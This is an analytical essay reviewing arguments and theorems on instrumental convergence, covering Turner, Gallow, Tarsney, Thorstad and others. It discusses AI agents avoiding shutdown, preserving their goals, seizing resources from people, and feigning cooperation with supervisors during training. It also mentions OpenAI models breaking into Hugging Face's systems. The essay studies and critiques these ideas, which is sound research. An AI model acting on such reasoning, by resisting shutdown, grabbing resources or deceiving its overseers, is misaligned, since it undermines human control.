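An agent can judge the whole future by today's goal, or judge each moment by whatever goal it has then. Suppose a machine can make ten paperclips a day for a hundred days, or make ten today and become a cake maker tomorrow. Under the first method, keeping its goal is worth 1,000 paperclips and changing it is worth ten. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the same result for utility maximisers: one that can foresee that an action would alter its utility function will never choose that action. Under the second method, the machine may be willing to become a cake maker. One commenter adds that it would do better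 still to give itself a goal so easy that success was certain, which is not what people want from a machine they build to do something.

Southan narrows his claim in the discussion. He agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually rational. He denies only that abandoning it is irrational, and he says that the argument does not predict what any agent will do. He also finds plausible a commenter's suggestion that developers will probably build systems that protect their values, because humans are roughly like that and current AI systems seem a little like it too. His remaining objection is that this reason does not cover a totally alien superintelligence, which Omohundro and Bostrom wanted their own reasons to cover.

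If the timing argument worked for changes of goal, it would seem to apply to being switched off too. A robot that is off has no goals, so by the same reasoning the coffee robot would make no mistake in letting somebody switch it off halfway to the kitchen. That is hard to believe of a machine that judges every action by whether the coffee will arrive. The reasoning is more plausible for someone who wants to finish a crossword tonight and does not mind losing interest by morning. The timing argument therefore fails for agents that judge the future by their present goals, but it is right that an agent could have goals it does not mind losing.

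### What counts as promoting a goal?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin grants that agents have an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes their goals, then asks what "promotes" means. The obvious answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline to compare against.

He finds counterexamples to each of the usual baselines. One baseline is the chance of success if the agent does nothing. If a job applicant called Artie will get the post only by doing nothing, then doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it can't raise his chance above that baseline. Another baseline is the chance of success just before the action. In a second example, Artie wants tenure and will probably publish regularly, so his chance is about 91 per cent. Publishing only occasionally would give him a 75 per cent chance,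 so by this baseline it counts as working against tenure, even though his chance would be one in a thousand if he published nothing.

Sharadin's solution is to compare one action with another. Acquiring extreme resources promotes a goal, *rather than* some alternative, if

P(goal | extreme resources) > P(goal | alternative)

Having a lot of resources helps with almost every goal when the alternative is having none, but this is not alarming, since agents will rarely face that choice. Sharadin suggests that we could even prevent it by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. It would be alarming if having a lot of resources also helped more than having a moderate amount, but he argues that this is false for many goals. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a million dollars is no more use than one dollar, and someone who wants to be middle class is better off without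 the million. Sharadin also considers accounts on which promoting a goal means bringing the world closer to matching it, and concludes that they do not support Bostrom's argument either.

The best reply is that a maximiser does not need an account of promotion, because it scores every available plan and picks the best without comparing them to a baseline. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, extreme resources are better than moderate ones, and a maximiser given a basic income would still seek more. Even a modest goal may slightly favour more resources if there is time to use them, as with the machine that kept recounting its 32 paperclips. Sharadin's gum example is an exception only because he wants the gum right now, and collecting a million dollars first would take too long.

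This reply preserves the danger for some goals but gives up the claim that it exists whatever the goal. Bostrom claimed it only for a wide range of goals, and Sharadin acknowledges that one harmless goal would not refute him. But Sharadin asks why we should expect a large share of a superintelligence's goals to need extreme resources, and says that sampling goals at random does not give that result. Listing examples can't settle the matter, because for every goal of buying one stick of gum there is another of buying as many as possible. He also sets aside the strength of these instrumental reasons, though he thinks they are probably very weak. A weak reason is enough to move an agent that has no competing reason, but it would not be enough to make Thorstad rob a bank.

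### Is the thesis too vague to predict anything?

Bostrom's definition uses the words "several", "a wide range", "likely" and "many" without putting a number on any of them. Arepo, a self-described non-expert, argues in the post *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (23 October 2026) that the concept may be too murky to have made any meaningful predictions about the real world, and suspects that nobody can repair the definition. Arepo adds that predictions made about whole categories of things before there is evidence have a very poor record. Even on the most charitable reading, Arepo considers the thesis a much worse model of AI behaviour than we should want, yet many people who expect an AI takeover rely on it. Arepo also criticises people for using the thesis to interpret the attack on Hugging Face.

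*Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia entry, states that a wide range of goals can lead to very similar strategies. Its example is a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. Anyone who found it could infer that technologically advanced aliens had made it, without knowing what it was for, because such cables would help with many different purposes. The inference could turn out to be wrong, but it is useful even though it leaves the machine's purpose open.

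However, this inference starts from a strategy and concludes that some agent with a purpose exists. Predicting a takeover requires the reverse inference, from an agent to its strategy, which depends on how many of the agent's possible goals favour that strategy in its actual situation. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, access to another company's systems helped OpenAI's models with a hard task, as the thesis would lead one to expect. But if the models had stayed where they were, a defender could have said that the task was too small, the risk too great or some other goal more important, so an outcome confirms the thesis only if someone has said beforehand what would count against it.

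One way to test the instrumental convergence thesis is to compare cases that differ in only one respect. If the thesis is a useful guide, an agent should seek more resources when its target is higher, and should resist interruption more when no one else can finish the job. A robot sent to fetch coffee, for example, should resist being switched off less if an identical robot in the next room could fetch it instead. Experimenters could check such predictions without deciding what "a wide range" of goals means. A claim about *most* goals is harder to test, because it needs a definite set of possible goals, a way of weighting them and a description of the world in which the agent acts.

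## Can it be proved that most goals favour keeping options open?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about which actions are best for most goals. The proofs require an exact description of a world, a set of possible goals and a way of counting them.

They modelled the world as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, like the whole screen in a game of Pac-Man. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. A goal is a reward function R, which gives each state a number.

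Suppose a robot starts in a lobby. It can switch itself off for good, or go through a one-way door into a hallway. From the hallway it can enter a library, a kitchen or a workshop, and each of these doors locks behind it. The robot can stay forever in four of this world's six states: off, library, kitchen and workshop. It receives a state's reward at every step it spends there. In this model, being off is a state like any other, with a reward that may be high or low.

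Later rewards usually count for less, as they did for Bostrom's impatient agent with its space probes. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, the total from a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 2 if γ is 0.5 and to 100 if γ is 0.99. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient, because most of its total comes from the distant future. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total.

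### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If V*(s) is the highest expected total that an agent with reward function R can earn from state s, then

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The average depends on a probability distribution over reward functions, which represents what an observer believes about the agent's goal. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction in front converts total reward into reward per step. Without it, power would grow without limit as γ approached 1. For example, a reward of 0.7 at every future step adds up to 0.7γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction gives 0.7.

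Suppose the reward of each state in the building is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Once the robot is off it has no choices, so its expected reward is the average, 1/2, and that is the power of being off. From the hallway it can go to whichever of three rooms has the highest reward. The highest of three such numbers is 3/4 on average, so the hallway has a power of 3/4. With n rooms the hallway's power would be n/(n + 1), so each extra room adds less than the one before.

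An action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. Entering the hallway is therefore more power-seeking than switching off, although it gives the robot no control over anybody. The robot gives up power as soon as it settles in the kitchen. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal explanation of the theorems, compares this to consumers, who gain money in order to spend it.

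These figures depend on the distribution of goals. If the only goal considered is to be off, then being off has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for results that hold for any starting distribution.

### What "most" means

They start with any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. They say something holds for "most" reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many of these reassignments support it as support the opposite. They define "most" for probability distributions in the same way. Their two main theorems, slightly simplified, are as follows.

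- States with more options have more power. If everything an agent can do from one state has a counterpart, after relabelling, among the things it can do from another, then the second state has at least as much power for most distributions.
- Keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the world that the agent can't enter in any other way, and one part contains a relabelled copy of the other. Then the action that leads to the larger part is optimal for most reward functions.

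The proof of the second theorem works by swapping rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes the smaller part the better choice, exchanging the rewards there with those of its copy in the larger part makes the larger part the better choice. Different assignments stay different after the exchange, so at least as many assignments favour the larger part as favour the smaller one.

The second theorem doesn't quite apply to the robot, because switching off takes one step and reaching a room takes two, so neither route is an exact copy of the other. The extra step matters if the robot is impatient. With γ almost zero, it cares only whether its next state is off or the hallway, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward. Turner and colleagues also consider the limit of patience, where an agent maximises its average reward over the long run. They prove that, for any particular state, such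 an agent will end up elsewhere under most reward functions if it has other states to stay in. An agent can't leave a shutdown state, so a patient agent will usually avoid entering one.

For a very patient robot, the hallway's reward hardly matters compared with the rewards of the four states where it can stay. If those four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state, including shutdown, has a one-in-four chance of being best.

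Counting gives the same answer without assuming any distribution. Suppose the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign them to the four states. Being off gets the 4 in six of these, because the other three numbers can be arranged among the rooms in six ways. Those six assignments favour switching off, and the other 18 favour going into the hallway. With 99 rooms, one assignment in a hundred would favour switching off. Similarly, a living player in Pac-Man can end up in thousands of states, but a player who touches a ghost gets only the "game over" screen.

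The action that gives an agent more power isn't always the one that more goals favour. Turner describes a small world in which, for one distribution of rewards, about 91 per cent of goals favour the path that leaves the agent with no further choices. Power depends on how much reward the agent could get on average, not on how many goals favour each path.

### Agents that do not find the best policy

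Real AI systems rarely find an optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument also applies without one. It simplifies Pac-Man to three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Death is best in two of them, and a fruit is best in the other four.

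Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers any procedure that turns some setting, such as a reward function, into a choice. Suppose that swapping values around turns each setting that leads to death into n different settings that lead to survival, and that no two of the original settings produce the same one. Then settings that lead to survival outnumber settings that lead to death by at least n to one. They call such a procedure retargetable. Even a very crude procedure can qualify, such as a dial with six positions of which only the first leads to the ghost, but a procedure that chooses the ghost at every setting does not.

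"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" argues that better training methods tend to produce agents that are more retargetable, meaning that designers can redirect them by changing the rewards. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm, DQN, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards cannot send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores more thoroughly, can probably learn to reach whatever the designers choose to reward. On this view, current agents do not resist their designers because they cannot learn such complicated behaviour, and this safety will disappear as training improves.

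The result also depends on what the settings describe. Suppose the character in Montezuma's Revenge dies unless it first climbs down a ladder. If rewards depend on where the character ends up, most reward functions favour climbing down, because a living character can reach more places. But if the agent considers only a reward attached to each of the five possible first moves, four in five ways of reassigning those rewards favour a different move, and the character dies. The same theorem therefore predicts self-preservation in the first case and the opposite in the second. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents of the second kind less worrying, but also less useful.

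### Goals that fit the training

Because training does not choose goals at random from all possible goals, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. In one of their examples, the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent with the goal of getting the coin would have behaved identically to one with the goal of reaching the end. When the coin was somewhere else, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

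Training gives no information about the rewards of states that the agent never visited, so swapping those rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well. Suppose the agent then enters a new situation, where it can either shut down or go to any of n states that it can keep revisiting. Krakovna and Kramar prove that at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training favour avoiding shutdown. If the building were new to the robot, the bound would again be three goals in four.

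They list the assumptions they hope later work will relax. The agent must learn a goal, and training must pick that goal at random from all those consistent with the agent's training. The world must be finite, rewards can't be negative and the agent must be patient. The agent must also be unable to return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. This last assumption makes the swapping valid, but it means that nothing the agent learned about the value of familiar states carries over to the new ones. That seems a poor description of a language model, which has read about nearly every kind of situation it will meet.

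### A world with resources

In a review of Turner's explanation, John Wentworth praised the definition of power but criticised the use of Markov decision processes. Each state describes the whole world at once, which makes it hard to represent resources or several agents competing for them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already modelled resources in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Their model divides the world into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each region. Actions in one region can produce resources that the agent uses in another.

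Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in the region where people live. Suppose also that it can take resources from there and recover at least what it used to get them, as solar panels eventually generate the energy it took to make them. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes something from the region. This remains true if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there. For example, if the state of the human region can change the agent's utility by at most 2 and using the resources elsewhere would add 5, the agent takes them.

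Richer resources in space would not protect the region, because the agent can use the region's resources as well. It would leave people alone only if taking their resources used up more than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible, partly because each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. The agent in their model will trade with people, but only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking what they have.

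The model bears more directly on people than the shutdown theorems do, but it also assumes more. It assumes that the agent maximises a sum in which people's region counts for little or nothing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts that a premise of this kind might, if true, support catastrophic goal pursuit, the claim that agents would seek power far enough to disempower humanity. He objects that the premise is about how the agent weighs people against other things, not about instrumental convergence.

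### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

In a 2026 paper, Thorstad makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. One is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, which is not the same as disempowering anyone. The robot can avoid shutdown by staying in the library permanently. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that they do not yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers other agents.

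A defender might say that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, and that people might use those same resources to close its options. Thorstad replies that disempowering people could also close options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. He takes this point from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who has proved related results about decision trees. Thorstad adds that power, as the theorems define it, is only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so even an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it.

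The objection is correct about what the theorems prove, but avoiding shutdown is not always as harmless as it is for the robot in the library. If people try to switch off an agent that is determined to stay on, it has to stop them, escape or change their minds. Turner and colleagues expect patient optimal agents to prevent people from switching them off if physically possible. To show that such agents would disempower humanity, one would also have to show that their best way of staying on is to take control from people generally, when they could often stay on just by doing what people want.

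*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence contains some truth but often predicts little, because in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by any relevant notion of power. According to the paper, the thesis should predict more when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with that much power could presumably still do most of what it could do without it, so its options are easier to compare. This partly answers Thorstad, but only for agents that already have a realistic chance of gaining that much power.

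### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that the danger seems too easy to remove. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a set of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, where it might do nothing but count sheep. With four such states and three rooms, there are 5,040 ways to assign seven different rewards, and 2,880 of them, or four in seven, put the highest reward in Dreamland. With enough dream states, nearly all assignments would put it there.

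He argues that this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If they accept the result, they must also accept that designers can make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If they reply that an intelligent agent would see that all the dream states are much the same, they give up counting states, which was their reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

The second reply is better because a defender can explain why the dream states should count as one. A robot that wants paperclips makes none in any dream state, so for that robot every dream state is as worthless as being off. If goals in general treat the dream states alike, Dreamland is one option alongside three rooms, and the chance that it is best goes back to one in four.

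This reply depends on the agent's goal being about the world outside Dreamland. That is reasonable for systems that people build to get things done, but it replaces a count of all possible goals with a judgement about which goals are likely. Critics can make such judgements too, and might, for example, expect developers to train systems that place great weight on obeying a request to shut down. Access to a hundred more rooms would not necessarily give such a robot more reason to disobey.

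An agent in Dreamland is also safer in the model than it would be in reality, because nothing in the model can interrupt it. A real computer needs electricity to count sheep, so an agent that wanted to keep counting for as long as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply, just as the coffee robot has a reason to disable its off switch.

### Permuted goals and trained goals

Thorstad also objects that we can learn little about what an agent will do with its actual values from what it would do with rearranged ones. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to rearrange the four numbers, and 18 of them favour a crime, the same proportion as favour the hallway in the robot's case. But this is no reason to expect Thorstad to commit a crime. Each further crime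 he thought of would increase the share of rearrangements that favour crime without making him more dangerous.

The count would matter if an agent could easily have ended up with any of the rearranged values. Thorstad thinks this is implausible for a capable system that learns about human values from reasonably well-chosen training. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this point. They describe their count as a guide for someone with no other information, and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which may be hard.

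The proportion of possible goals that favour keeping options open may not show how likely training is to produce such a goal. Almost all the rules that fit a thousand worked additions give wrong answers to new sums. Neural networks can still learn to add from examples, because training favours some rules over others. Training may also favour some goals over others, and those goals could be dangerous or safe.

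Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is the closest formal answer, since it rearranges only the rewards that training leaves open. But it assumes that training picks at random among the goals that fit, an assumption Thorstad disputes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives an argument that does not rely on counting goals. A system with a broad, misaligned goal might behave well in training because it expects its supervisors to penalise anything else. It would then earn high rewards, and training would strengthen the goal that led it to behave well.

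This kind of answer is better because it describes a process that could produce the dangerous goals. It explains why training might fail to remove such a goal, but only if the system has already acquired the goal and understands its supervisors well enough to pretend to cooperate. Experiments that test whether trained models resist shutdown are better evidence on this point than any count of permutations.

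### Turner's later view

In May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of his informal explanation of the theorems. He still thought it beautiful, but called it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and objected to its "cripplingly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions". A trained network need not have the reward as its goal, so a theorem about the best policy for a reward function may be little help in predicting the policy that training with that reward would produce.

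The note is less critical of the later work with Tadepalli, which Turner thought treated reward functions more realistically. To connect its theorem to advanced AI, that paper explicitly speculates that a highly capable agent may come to pursue goals it represents internally, and that different rewards in training may give it different goals. If so, the counting argument could apply to those goals, but only with some account of how likely training is to produce each one.

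## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown?

Suppose an agent can go left and then choose between outcomes A and B, or go right and get outcome C. An observer who knows nothing about its goals can count the possible rankings of the three outcomes, as in the simplified game of Pac-Man. C comes first in two of the six rankings, so if every ranking is equally likely, the agent has a two-thirds chance of going left. Turner and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to rewards that arrive over time, but it also works in a simple decision tree.

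Two philosophers have used such trees to examine how much the reasoning can predict. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow concludes that it supports little of Bostrom's list of convergent means. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is useful for most goals, but proves that it often yields no prediction. Both philosophers assume an expected-utility maximiser with random goals, but they disagree about what an agent's goals can concern and what "random" means.

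### Gallow's three biases

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Each possible world (a complete history of the universe) has a number measuring how well it would satisfy her desires. Gallow draws these numbers at random, assuming that every world has the same expected value, that values above and below that average are equally likely, and that Sia's value for one world is independent of her value for any other.

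A world in this sense includes Sia's own actions, so winning a prize honestly and stealing it happen in different worlds, and she may care about the difference. Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. Biases appear only when she has at least three options or makes several choices in a row.

The first bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many different worlds, its expected utility is an average of many independent values, and the high ones tend to cancel out the low ones. An act with one certain result keeps whatever extreme value that result happens to have, so it is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. If Sia's values follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

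√(Σ P(w)²)

where P(w) is the probability of world w if she performs the act. This comes to 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for two equally likely results and 0.1 for a hundred.

The bias against acts with uncertain results is modest. Suppose Sia has two acts with certain results and one with two equally likely results. She chooses the uncertain act about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if there were no bias. If that act has a hundred equally likely results instead, the figure falls to about 25 per cent. Gallow proves that in a choice between n acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen. For three acts this minimum is 25 per cent, so the figure can't fall much further.

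Sia also tends to keep her desires. In Gallow's example, she can keep them and then choose between a and b, or change to desires that will make her choose a. She has kept her desires in two of the three worlds that can result, as in the tree with A, B and C. If the values she assigns to these worlds all come from the same distribution, the probability that she keeps her desires is two-thirds. Gallow expects the same tendency in many other decisions, though not all.

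The remaining bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and taking one ends the game. If she knows all the prizes in advance, she takes the first only if she likes it best, so she waits with a probability of nine in ten. Gallow finds this bias both in agents that settle on a complete plan at the start and stick to it, and in agents that work out what they will want to do later and choose their first step accordingly.

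A bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk death, as Gallow shows with a game of Russian roulette. At each turn the agent, Sia, can stop and stay alive for certain, or pull the trigger and face a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again, for up to nine rounds. She therefore has ten possible plans, nine of which begin with pulling the trigger. If she is equally likely to choose any plan, there is a 90% chance that she pulls the trigger at least once.

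### Do the biases make catastrophe the default?

Gallow thinks not, partly because a bias can make an act more likely than its alternatives without making it likely. People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will say either. This is a fair description of the bias against chance, but it is less reassuring about the bias towards more choices, which gave a probability of nine in ten in the game with prizes.

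His stronger reason is that nobody has shown whether the biases make Sia more or less likely to try to eliminate humanity. A world without people might be more predictable, but the result of an attempt to eliminate them would depend on how they responded, so the attempt could leave a great deal to chance. It might also leave Sia with fewer choices afterwards, a point Thorstad borrowed. Depending on what she wants, people might interfere with her desires in some ways and help satisfy them in others.

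Some people suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence would seek resources and technology because the drawbacks of getting them would be so small. He replied that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. His reply is convincing if the drawback is, say, having to break a promise. It is less convincing for time and energy, because a more capable agent needs less of both to get the same result, and with most goals it would have other uses for what it saves.

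### Objections to Gallow's model

When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* on LessWrong, Jeremy Gillen objected that most agents with random desires would first gain more control over the world and then use it later. Gallow replied that any particular plan is as likely to be better than any other particular plan as to be worse. He said that plans to gain power do benefit from the bias towards first steps that open up more plans, but that they also tend to be less predictable, which counts against them. He had no idea which bias was stronger.

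In a reply that appears in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, Gillen pointed out that the instrumental convergence thesis is about what the best plan contains, not how two given plans compare. Each ticket in a 100-ticket lottery is equally likely to win, but a person who holds 99 of them will probably win. Similarly, nearly all the best plans could begin with improving technology even if Sia is no more likely to prefer one given plan to another.

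Gillen also suggested a case in which neither bias applies. The world is perfectly predictable, the number of available actions never changes, and technology makes each action's effect ten times as large.

A small version of Gillen's case shows that whether an agent is likely to choose technology depends on what its desires are about. The world is a single number that starts at zero, and the agent has ten moves. Each move raises or lowers the number by 0.01, but the agent may spend its first move on technology that makes every later change 0.1. If the agent wants to finish as close as possible to a target that is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, technology gets it closer for 80 per cent of targets. If instead it gives an independent random value to every complete sequence of moves, as in Gallow's model, the best sequence includes technology only one time in three, because there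 are 512 sequences with technology and 1,024 without it.

Other commenters objected to the independence assumption itself, because an agent will normally give similar values to similar worlds. One proposed a Gaussian process, a standard way of generating random functions whose values at nearby points are related. Gallow asked his critics which distribution over desires he should use instead. He had picked the most natural one he could think of, trying to be charitable to the instrumental convergence thesis.

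The critics are right that independence is unrealistic. A paperclip maximiser gives equal value to two histories that differ only in the weather, and almost any goal that people can put into words ignores most of the details of history. Independence also explains the odd result about Russian roulette. If Sia instead values all the ways of staying alive about equally, and prefers them to death, each further round only adds danger, so she stops at once. But correcting the assumption also supports part of Gallow's case. In the small example, the technology looked useful because the agent was assumed to care only about where the number finished, so the result did not follow from rationality alone.

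### Tarsney's definitions of power

Tarsney builds a similar assumption into his model. His agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, and its utility function assigns each final outcome a value between 0 and 1. Several paths can lead to the same outcome, and the agent does not care which one it took. This is his main difference from Gallow, whose agent, Sia, can care about the path as much as the outcome. As a result, none of Sia's acts ever gives her everything that another would.

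A utility function is random, in Tarsney's sense, if it comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- Symmetry: swapping the values of any outcomes leaves the probability of the whole assignment unchanged.
- Regularity: the distribution does not rule out any region of possible assignments, however small.
- Non-uniformity: the agent has zero probability of valuing every outcome equally, since it would then have no goals.

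Gallow assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Tarsney instead assumes symmetry, which allows those values to be related, but only if every pair is related in the same way. The objection about similar worlds still partly applies, because under this assumption two futures that differ by one tree are no more likely to have similar values than a thriving city and a burnt one.

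Tarsney calls a ranking of positions in the tree *weakly* instrumentally convergent if a random agent choosing between any two positions is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one. The ranking is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must be true for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

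He measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. His four definitions support convergence claims of different strengths.

| Position X gives more power than position Y if | Convergence |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | Strict |
| Y's lotteries all lie in the interior of X's range, so that X extends them in every direction | Absolute |
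| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more, once the outcomes are relabelled | Weak only |
| Y's lotteries all lie in the interior of X's range once the outcomes are relabelled | Strict |

Survival roughly fits the first definition, because an agent that stays in operation can usually do nothing, and so get whatever would have happened without it, or do something else. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money and computing power come close to the second definition if they help whatever the agent's goals are. Where the second definition applies, an agent with any goals will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position.

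Gallow had warned that if power is defined as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful only in a trivial sense, as birthday candles would be if getting them required no sacrifice. Tarsney grants that his first two results are elementary and that real options are rarely, if ever, related in the ways they describe, because nearly every choice closes off something. He still finds the results informative as idealisations, just as results about free information are informative even though information is never quite free.

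In the tree with A, B and C, going left gives more power by the third definition, because relabelling C as A turns the right-hand option into part of the left-hand one. Tarsney's theorem guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to go left as right. In this tree, the probability of going left is exactly two-thirds for every distribution that meets his conditions, because symmetry makes each outcome equally likely to be the agent's favourite.

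### Options that power cannot rank

In a modified tree, going left lets the agent rule out one of three outcomes, with an even chance of each of the other two. Going right lets it give one outcome of its choice a probability of 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. Neither side's options include the other's, even after relabelling the outcomes, because an agent that goes left cannot give any outcome a probability above 1/2, and one that goes right cannot give any outcome a probability below 1/5.

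If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, the agent's choice depends on the one in the middle.

| Value of the middle outcome | Expected utility of going left | Expected utility of going right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Tarsney calls an agent "easy to please" if it finds most outcomes nearly ideal. Such an agent mainly wants to avoid the few bad outcomes, so it goes left. A "hard to please" agent finds most outcomes nearly worthless, so it goes right for a better chance of the one it likes.

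If the three values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, two-thirds of agents go left, just as in the first tree. Unlike in the first tree, though, this fraction depends on the distribution. If almost all agents are hard to please, almost all of them go right, and that distribution can still meet Tarsney's three conditions.

He uses trees of this kind to prove that no ranking that compares every pair of positions can be even weakly convergent. One natural candidate is the average, over all possible events, of the highest probability the agent could give each event. In this tree the average is about 0.69 for going left and 0.65 for going right, so going left ranks as more powerful. But using this measure to predict what a population of hard-to-please agents will do gives the wrong answer. An observer needs to know something about their goals to predict their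 behaviour.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better than having absolute power, because it could then choose its favourite outcome. Expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities of outcomes, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

Suppose the last tree had a third option that let the agent choose one outcome to have a probability of 99 per cent, with the remaining 1 per cent split evenly between the other two. A hard-to-please agent could raise its expected utility from 0.60 to 0.99 by taking it. An agent that valued two outcomes at 1 would still do better by going left, but only by 0.005. Going left would be better only if the middle outcome were worth more than about 0.99, so nearly all the disagreement between the two kinds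 of agent would disappear.

That comparison leaves out what the agent could lose by seeking power. If an attempt to gain absolute power would succeed with probability q and otherwise lead to an outcome worth 0, the agent should try only if q is greater than the expected utility it could get without trying. From the left-hand position, the hard-to-please agent would try if its chance of success were better than even. The agent with two ideal outcomes would never try, because it is already certain to get one of them. Tarsney makes the same point more generally, saying that near-absolute power tempts most expected-utility maximisers unless their other prospects are already very good or seeking power has very large downsides.

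His result therefore predicts most about an AI system that far outmatches everyone who could resist it, and least about the systems researchers can now observe. In a world more like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and pursuing power is risky, he thinks the thesis may predict relatively little.

Tarsney also considers agents that care about their own actions, as Sia can. An agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might refuse it whatever the benefits, so no goal would be absolutely convergent among such agents. He suggests that the weaker forms of convergence could still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent should consider an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it. But this reasoning doesn't apply to an observer who knows that developers have tried to train the system to avoid seeking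 power.

Gallow remarks that a more likely act may still be unlikely. Tarsney notes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow could agree, since he denies only that the present arguments establish such odds.

### Are random goals a good model of ignorance?

The phrase "a random goal" has no definite meaning until somebody says how to pick one. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, an online essay, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the same circle. The probability is one in three if you choose the chord's two endpoints at random, one in two if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through that point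 at right angles to the radius, and one in four if you choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. Each method seems fair, and nothing in the puzzle favours one of them.

The ten-move example has the same difficulty, because two ways of representing total ignorance of the agent's goal give different results. Technology was the best first move for 80 per cent of agents when their targets were chosen at random, but for a third when whole sequences of moves were given random values.

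A reader of the essay replied that the choice of sampling method matters less for the question people care about most, because goals that are friendly to people make up a tiny share under almost any method, unless somebody deliberately builds information about people into it. The essay's author answered that hardly any of the possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs quite easily. AI systems that do not kill people might also be a tiny share of the possibilities but easy to produce, though nobody yet knows how hard it is to build a process that selects for them.

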